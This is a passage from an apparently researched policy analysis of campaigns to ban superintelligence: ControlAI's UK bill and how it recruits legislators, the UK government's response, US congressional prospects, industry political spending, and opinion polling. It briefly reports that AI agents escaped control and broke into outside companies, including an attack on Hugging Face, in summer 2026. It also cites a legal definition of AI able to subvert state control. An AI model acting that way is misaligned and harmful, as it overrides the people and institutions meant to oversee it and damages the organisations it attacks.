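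Under that definition, a system is superintelligent if it could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Lawmakers therefore don't have to settle how many tasks a machine must do better than people. An AI that outperformed every accountant and lawyer would be legal if the state could still control it, but a much narrower system that could disable the army might be illegal.

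The difficulty is that nobody can safely test whether a machine could defeat the state. The draft therefore also restricts what ControlAI calls precursors, the steps that would bring superintelligence closer:

- **Resources.** Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and report suspected offences.
- **Skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against making AI better at hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, or developing weapons and other dangerous technology without meaningful human direction.
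- **Accelerants.** Letting AI carry out AI research largely on its own would be a crime, with the same penalties as building superintelligence.

These restrictions would apply to AI far less capable than superintelligence. The main offence includes work designed to make AI materially better at one of the listed skills, and good intentions are no defence. A security company that trained a model to break into computers by itself, to find weaknesses before criminals did, might be committing a crime punishable by life in prison. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would have to make sure people approved each important stage of any research its models carried out.

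The prohibition would also bind the Crown, so the government could not build superintelligence either. This partly answers Dean Ball's worry about concentrated power, but the government would be responsible for enforcing the law against itself.

### How ControlAI recruits legislators

ControlAI asks for little at first and for more as its list of supporters grows. Its campaign in Britain has gone through roughly these steps:

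1. **A private briefing.** Staff write to legislators, often without an introduction, and offer to explain the risk of extinction from AI. They had briefed more than 70 politicians across the United Kingdom by May 2025. The group also gives members of the public a form for writing to their representatives.
2. **A public statement.** ControlAI asks those it has briefed to recognise superintelligence as a security threat and support binding rules for the most powerful AI. Sobel wrote in 2026 that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians in doing so.
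3. **Help with debates.** On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked the government about its plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Parallel Parliament (2026) records that he began by thanking ControlAI for its support. So did Baroness Foster, who pointed out that this was the second such debate in the House of Lords within a month, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).
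4. **A modest change to the law.** Sobel proposed an amendment for an AI "kill switch". More than ten MPs from several parties backed it, and ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says it could have been the first legal definition of superintelligence.
5. **A complete bill.** ControlAI supplied the text, so Sobel did not have to find his own experts to write it.
6. **Pressure on the prime minister.** Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support it.

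The second step makes the later ones easier because a long list of colleagues builds the kind of "common knowledge" that the 2023 extinction statement was meant to create.

Sobel was already sympathetic. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he says he recently signed an open letter, probably the October Statement, calling for an international prohibition. He also wants British law to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, and reminds his party that its manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that build the most powerful models.

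The campaign began well before AI agents broke into outside companies in the summer of 2026. Those incidents can't explain the January debates or the May draft, but they probably brought the bill much more attention.

ControlAI's role in the American bill is less clear. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti writes that his group shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties. He does not claim that Sanders and Casar used it. He says his draft would leave other AI development alone, whereas their bill would pause all training above a fixed scale, which is a reason to doubt that they copied it. But their clause about overthrowing the government resembles ControlAI's British definition, so the group may have influenced part of the text.

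### The government's refusal

The signatories of the 11 September letter to Burnham included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, who once led the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, both signed. The signatories wanted Britain to use its presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to build a "coalition of the willing" for an international agreement.

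Seventy is about one in twenty members of the two houses, and well below the 125 or more who had supported ControlAI's general call for binding rules. The difference is consistent with a specific ban attracting fewer people than a broad demand for regulation, though some of the others may not have had time to sign.

On the day the bill was introduced, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that UK ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower measures on national security. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government also rejected a kill switch.

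The bill had almost no chance of passing without the government's help. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP ten minutes to argue for a new law. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

The bill's next stage, a second reading at which MPs debate its general principles, was due on 13 November but did not take place. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills for that day, but not Sobel's. Sobel may have postponed it, as sponsors often do when a bill has no hope of being reached. A place near the end of the list would have made little difference, because the first few bills usually take up the whole sitting and a single MP can block any that remain by calling out "object".

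MPs had another chance to discuss the subject six days later, in a debate planned for 19 November that Ben Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, had secured. According to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026), he intended to call for limits on "runaway machine intelligence" and binding rules for the most powerful systems. Such debates put pressure on ministers but do not change the law.

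By the end of the month Burnham sounded much more like the campaigners. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he warned a committee of MPs on 30 November about AI that improves itself without human direction. He asked for international agreement on four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
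- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham hopes that the G20 will agree on a "Manchester Compact" along these lines in 2027. The letter had asked him to use the G20 presidency for a different purpose, since the guardrails would all let companies keep building more capable AI. He said his concern came from the government's AI Security Institute and from conversations with the heads of AI companies. The institute had told him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it was highly uncertain about this.

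Burnham also said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance as an issue since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. ControlAI may have contributed to that growth, but so did the summer's incidents and an AI-assisted cyberattack on the pensions ministry.

Sobel is also working on a less drastic law. He chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry behind *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, which recommended a single AI regulator and stricter duties for riskier systems. No British regulator can currently test an AI model before release or block it, and companies cooperate with the AI Security Institute voluntarily. A bill that closed those gaps would have a better chance of government support than a ban.

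### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

The largest vote the American coalition has won was to stop a law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have prevented states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators rewrote the clause so that states that regulated AI would lose access to some federal broadband money.

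Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against copying musicians' voices. She first negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with its main defender, Senator Ted Cruz. It made exceptions for laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Critics objected that a court could still strike down such laws if they placed too heavy a burden on AI companies. Blackburn then abandoned the compromise and proposed removing the moratorium. Early on 1 July, Cruz and every other senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to remove it.

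Opposition to the moratorium had come from both parties and from outside Congress. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups, musicians and unions had written against it, and Steve Bannon campaigned against it on his programme. These opponents did not have to agree on what an AI law should contain. A conservative who wanted to protect children and a progressive who wanted to prevent biased hiring software could both vote to let states keep regulating AI, but to vote for a federal ban they would have had to settle who should have authority over AI.

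The result also makes senators' opposition to the moratorium look more widespread than it was. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all the Democrats voted for removal, only four Republicans had to join them. Once the compromise had collapsed and defeat was certain, senators who liked the moratorium had little reason to go on record supporting it. Their leaders also wanted to pass the rest of the budget.

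Republicans tried again that autumn to put a similar moratorium into the annual defence bill, but failed. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States still passed their own laws, including one in California that requires leading developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws set mandatory standards, but none prohibits superintelligence.

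### The White House and the industry's money

President Trump is the most powerful opponent of binding rules. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham with Trump, who has made winning the AI race against China a national priority and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget.

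The Trump administration has not been entirely dismissive. Miotti quotes Vice President J.D. Vance as telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". But Vance's request, like the voluntary accord that Trump signed with six companies, leaves the decision to the companies.

Much of the industry's political money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The best known, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. It wants a single national framework, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would eliminate jobs and help China win.

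Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Spending on this scale can influence other politicians even if it doesn't decide the race, because anyone considering sponsoring a similar law now knows they might be targeted too.

Some technology donors are funding the other side. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. The group is separate from the London polling firm Public First.

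| Organisation | What it wants | Money raised or committed by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | A national framework in place of state AI laws | $125 million raised in 2025 |
| Meta's own super PACs | State politicians who are friendly to the AI industry | About $65 million |
| Public First Action | Safety rules, and no federal override of state laws without strong national ones | $20 million from Anthropic alone |
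| Future of Life Institute | Human control of AI | $8 million for advertising |

These are not final totals, but they suggest that opponents of state regulation had several times as much money as its supporters. Little of the money in the table was for a ban. Anthropic's chief executive rejects even a pause, and Public First Action supports safety standards. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition, but as a charity it could not support candidates. A politician who backed the Sanders–Casar bill could expect well-funded opponents and no comparable source of help.

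### Did AI affect the midterms?

Landes reports that Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate in November 2026. Soon afterwards Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari renewed the call to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Her party's victory gives her a better chance of being heard, but it doesn't show that voters wanted either measure.

The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War, so Democrats could have expected gains even if nobody had mentioned AI. In a Bryson Gillette poll before the vote, most registered voters said they opposed companies building superintelligence, but that opinion may not have decided their votes.

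To find out whether the issue of AI changed votes, researchers could compare similar districts and see whether candidates who supported strict AI rules did better than other members of their party. Counting how many candidates backed by super PACs won would be much weaker evidence, because these groups often back likely winners and run advertisements about other issues. In 2024 Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent more than $130 million on elections, and its advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency.

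### The votes on data centres

AI was more directly at stake in local ballots. Landes, using tracking cited by the technology site Tom's Hardware, reports roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres. About 33 restrictive measures passed. These votes are better evidence than a poll of how much the issue matters to people, because they had to turn out and their decision had consequences.

They are weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence. The main complaints were about electricity bills, noise and pressure on local infrastructure. A town with no objection to AI research could vote against a data center because it would raise power prices. A voter who feared extinction might see no point in blocking it if the same computers would just go to the next county.

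Fear of AI itself may still have added some votes, since support for a local ban fell in the AI Policy Institute's June poll when the alternative included rules for AI. But the institute polled likely voters nationwide, whereas a measure usually reaches the ballot only where residents are already angry about a particular project. For the same reason, the 33 victories don't show how the average American town would vote.

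Even so, local restrictions could slow AI development, which the bills in Congress have not done. Companies need large data centres to train their most advanced models, and each refusal delays them. But they can build in communities that want the tax revenue, or pay for their own power supply. Paying for their own power would address the voters' main complaint without changing the danger from superintelligence.

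### What the new Congress could pass

The Sanders–Casar bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If Democrats win control of Congress, their leaders could then give it a hearing, but Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. With the narrowest majorities, 218 representatives and 51 senators, Democrats would need 72 House Republicans and 16 Republican senators to join them, even if every Democrat supported the ban. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least nine Republican senators would have to help before the bill could reach the president.

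A ban has no realistic prospect of that much Republican support at present, but weaker measures might attract it. In 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced one bill to require federal testing of advanced AI and another to keep AI companions away from children. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft circulated by a Republican and a Democrat, begins with rules for the most advanced AI. Such proposals could still fail over whether federal rules should replace state rules, the question that divided Congress in 2025.

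Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill the president needs. The only veto Congress overrode in Trump's first term was of the annual defence bill, in January 2021, when many Republicans put military funding ahead of his objections. Safety tests for AI used by the armed forces would fit naturally into a defence bill. A ban on superintelligence would be much harder to include, because opponents could hold up the whole bill until the ban was removed.

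Democratic committee chairs don't need the president's signature to demand documents from AI companies or question their executives under oath. Hearings on the summer's escapes could produce evidence that changes Republican votes. In Britain, a government with a majority in the Commons can pass almost any law it wants, so campaigners there need to persuade Burnham more than they need another 70 signatures.

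## Do the coalitions reflect public opinion or shape it?

The coalitions mostly reflect public opinion. About half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, two years before the Statement on Superintelligence, and that share has hardly changed since. Public opinion also changed little after AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and insiders warned of extinction that September. The coalitions reflect the opinions of elites, the people with unusual influence over policy or opinion, less well. The lists of signatories include people from both parties, but members of Congress seem to disagree about AI along party lines much more than voters do.

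### What people thought before the Statement

If the signatories are voicing a concern that the public already had, it should appear in polls taken before they signed. If the concern instead comes from famous signatories and news of incidents, it should rise after each prominent signing or news report.

The Statement cannot have created support that pollsters measured before its release. The Future of Life Institute finished its survey 17 days before it released the Statement, and just under two-thirds of respondents already wanted an immediate pause. Two years earlier, in 2023, YouGov asked voters whether regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. Only 16 per cent disagreed and 21 per cent didn't know, according to PC Gamer.

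Earlier appeals could still have influenced these answers, because YouGov asked the question six months after the pause letter. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites an argument by Neri and Cozman that experts' public statements can make people more aware of existential risk even when there have been few incidents. That argument was reasonable when they made it in 2019, but there have been serious incidents since.

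Some of the public's caution is older than the recent letters. In 2018 the researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found that 82 per cent of Americans thought AI and robots needed careful management, though more people supported developing AI than opposed it. Films have also played a part. The Los Angeles Times reports that Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to "Terminator", but that his own main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job.

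### The same questions over time

The best test is to repeat a question in the same words. Four pollsters have done this with questions about AI in general. The table shows the share of Americans who chose the negative answer each time and the main events between polls.

| Date | Pew: more concerned than excited | Gallup: more harm than good | Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | Reuters/Ipsos: negative effect on society |
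|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38% | – | – | – |
| **Spring 2023: pause letter and extinction statement** | | | | |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | – | – |
| April–June 2025 | 50% | 31% | 44% | – |
| **October 2025: Statement on Superintelligence** | | | | |
| March–June 2026 | 52% | 39% | 55% | 39% or less |
| **July 2026: attack on Hugging Face** | | | | |
| August 2026 | – | – | – | 36% |
| **September 2026: insiders' warnings and calls for a slowdown** | | | | |
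| September 2026 | – | – | 53% | 39% |

The columns are not comparable with each other. Pew and Gallup offer a middle answer, which many people choose. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five random-sample surveys with different wording and finds more negative than positive views in each.

The largest rise in Pew's series came between 2022 and 2023. The two open letters appeared in that period, but millions of people also first used ChatGPT then. Either could have caused the rise, and the letters were partly a response to the new chatbots.

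Two of the series also rose between 2025 and 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, reports an 11-point increase over 11 months, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports an eight-point increase over a year. The Statement appeared during both periods. Pew found a rise of only two points, which could be due to chance.

Fear for jobs is a more likely cause of these rises than the Statement. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 per cent, while the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose by only five points, to 74 per cent. In Gallup's survey, adults under 30 turned against AI more than any other age group, and the share of them who expected it to cut jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent. Gallup's national figure for 2026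 is also no higher than in 2023.

The attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings had little visible effect on the polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second release under almost the same title, describes its September result as "little changed" from March. If both polls had March's margin of error of 3.3 points, the true change could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the Reuters/Ipsos figure rose by three points between August and September, reaching its highest level since the question was first asked in March. Polls of this size often differ by that much by chance.

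Quinnipiac's September poll also found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac did not ask about this in March, so it is unclear whether the summer's news raised the figure. Even after that news, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33 per cent worried more about the agents. Given four options for the pace of development, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Most people therefore still wanted less than the Statement calls for.

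All four series are limited here because none of their repeated questions mentions superintelligence or a ban. A person can become more afraid of losing control of AI without expecting it to do more harm in daily life. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on yearly surveys in many countries, also finds that opinions about AI are changing more slowly than the technology. A few weeks of news may therefore be too short a time to judge its effect on opinion.

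Timing alone cannot show what caused a change, or why there was none. Everyone in the country lived through the same events, so there is no comparison group. Several things happened at once, including layoffs, disputes over data centres and an election campaign. Public opinion can also influence the organisers, who may launch an appeal when they see that people are already worried. The Future of Life Institute's advertising offers a better test, because it ran in only five states. Researchers could ask the same questions there and in similar states before and after the advertising ran.

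### Republicans and Democrats have moved in opposite directions

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows large changes within the parties, even though Pew's national figure has stayed steady. The party figures include independents who lean towards each party.

| More concerned than excited | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
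| Democrats | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Concern rose by 18 points among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but hardly changed among moderates in either party.

This pattern suggests the influence of elite cues, which are signals from trusted public figures that lead people to adopt a position. President Trump promotes rapid AI development, and most of the change came after he returned to office in January 2025. But Republican concern had begun to fall before then, so he can't be the only cause. Democrats may be reacting to him or to the technology itself, since the share who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 58 to 75 per cent in two years.

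Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck and Johnnie Moore all signed the Statement. If many conservatives had followed them, Republican concern should have risen, but it stayed level between 2025 and 2026. It might have fallen without them, but there is no sign that they changed its direction.

### Experiments on news and endorsements

Experiments can test whether a message changes opinion by showing it to some people and not to others. YouGov's 2023 experiment on a six-month AI pause came close to testing the effect of an endorsement. Mentioning the technology leaders who wanted the pause made no clear difference to support, but the question also described their fears, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the endorsement from that of the argument.

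News about AI can have a clearer effect. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes experiments in which Americans read about political candidates who used AI to deceive voters. Reading these accounts increased support for stopping AI development but did little damage to the candidates' parties. Participants were asked whether governments should immediately stop and forbid powerful AI systems "for the time being". In one group of 1,477 people who on average liked Republicans much better than Democrats, 41 per cent said yes.

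Direct persuasion works best on people who are new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50 to 70 per cent after an evening of talks at Harvard in March 2026. Among people with little prior knowledge, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Only 89 people completed both surveys, and all of them had chosen to attend, so the general public might react less strongly.

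For better evidence on endorsements, we have to look at other issues:

- **Party figures.** The political scientists David Broockman and Daniel Butler worked with American state legislators, who sent letters to randomly chosen constituents explaining where they stood on an issue. Many voters adopted the legislator's position, even when the letter gave little reason for it.
- **Scientists.** A 2024 experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries told some of them that climate scientists agree on the human causes of climate change. They became much better informed about what scientists think and slightly more worried, but no more supportive of public action.
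- **Clergy.** After Pope Francis published his encyclical on the environment in 2015, liberals who had heard of it were more concerned about climate change than other liberals, and conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics tended to doubt the Pope's credibility on the subject. This was a survey, not an experiment, so it cannot show that the encyclical caused the difference.
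- **Celebrities.** The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore estimated that Oprah Winfrey's endorsement brought Barack Obama about a million votes in the 2008 primaries. They compared places where her magazine and book club were more and less popular. It is easier to sway a choice between two candidates of the same party than an opinion on a disputed policy.

The experiment with legislators most closely resembles what the coalitions hope to achieve, because it involved real politicians taking actual positions. It suggests that a sitting Republican senator who backed a ban might win over more Republican voters than a famous scientist could. The climate experiment is discouraging for the Statement, since even a strong consensus among scientists did not increase support for action, and AI researchers have no such consensus.

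### What officials and legislators think

Wealthier and better-educated people are less cautious about AI than the rest of the public. In their seven-country experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg compared people with high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job with everyone else. This group favoured safety over innovation less strongly, but favoured government rules over company rules more strongly. Quinnipiac's March poll found a similar difference in the United States, where 16 per cent of people in households earning more than $200,000 a year were very excited about AI, compared with 4 per cent of those in households earning less than $50,000. Few of the well-off people in either study make policy.

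In *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* (NOTUS, 2026), Anusha Mathur classified 256 members of Congress by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 per cent in each party held the opposite view.

Voters are much less divided by party than Congress is. In Pew's 2026 survey, Republicans and Democrats were only seven points apart on whether AI made them more concerned than excited. The gap is wider on some questions, and the Pulse of NH reports that 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. That 16-point gap is still far smaller than the one Mathur found in Congress.

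Mathur calls her method subjective. She usually classified members as critical of AI because they had sponsored stronger safeguards, which many people who like AI would also support. When she showed members her classifications, so many Democrats objected to "critical" that she moved a dozen of them to "mixed". Some of them may be more worried than they want to appear, given how much the industry spends on elections.

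Congressional staff seem less divided than the members they work for. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules for AI. According to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 37 per cent wanted only federal rules, the approach Trump favours, and aides from the two parties nearly agreed. In Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), a survey of federal policymakers and senior staff, AI came first among the areas most in need of more federal regulation. These surveys show demand for rules but do not show how many staff would support a ban.

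National security officials have answered questions closer to the coalition's main fear. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Most respondents expected AGI within a few years and superintelligence soon after. Over half put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control "at or above" the level they would accept. That group may include people who think the risk is just acceptable, so fewer than half might call it too high. The sample was small, and 93 per cent were already involved in AI policy, so it may not represent security officials in general. The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so news of it cannot explain the answers.

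The summer's events may have influenced politicians more than the public. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes lawmakers from both parties proposing AI safety measures amid growing concern that developers could lose control of their models. Legislators can respond to an incident even when opinion polls don't change, because the incident gives them a reason to hold a hearing or introduce a bill.

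Republicans and Democrats cooperated more easily on AI policy when it was new. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied several state laws. They found broad support for AI rules in both parties, though only 129 of the 7,355 legislators they contacted took part. Legislators often deferred to academics, whom neither party saw as opponents. Agreement became harder as lobbying increased, AI became linked to issues that already divided the parties, and mild proposals gave way to stricter ones. A ban is about as strict as a proposal can be, so the coalition may also divide along party lines even though it includes both Republicans and Democrats.

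### What a list of signatories can prove

A list of signatories can't show how common support is among the people who might have signed. It gives the number who agreed, but not how many the organisers asked, how many refused or how many never heard about it. Suppose there are 10,000 prominent people whose signatures an organiser would want. If only 3 per cent of them support a ban, a thorough search could still produce 300 names. If 90 per cent support it, an organiser who contacts 350 people might end up with a list of about the same length.

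Organisers also seek variety when choosing whom to approach. The Future of Life Institute wanted conservatives and religious leaders on its list, so the balance between left and right reflects its recruiting, and does not show whether the two sides support a ban equally. A random survey of former officials or clergy would answer that question far better, even with a few hundred replies.

One sincere signature is enough to disprove the claim that nobody in a certain group holds a view. Before 2025, a critic could describe fear of superintelligence as a concern of computer scientists and their donors. Since then, an adviser to President Obama and a strategist for President Trump have signed the same demand for prohibition, along with a Franciscan monk, an evangelical leader, a retired admiral and several actors.

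Some of these signatures are also stronger evidence than others that the signer means it, because some signers risk more. A conservative broadcaster who signs alongside prominent Democrats, against the policy of a president he supports, risks annoying his audience and his allies, while a computer scientist who has warned about AI for years risks very little by signing again.

Most of the politicians who signed the Statement had left office, so they no longer needed donors, party leaders or votes. Both lawmakers who announced the American bill to ban superintelligence caucus with the Democrats.
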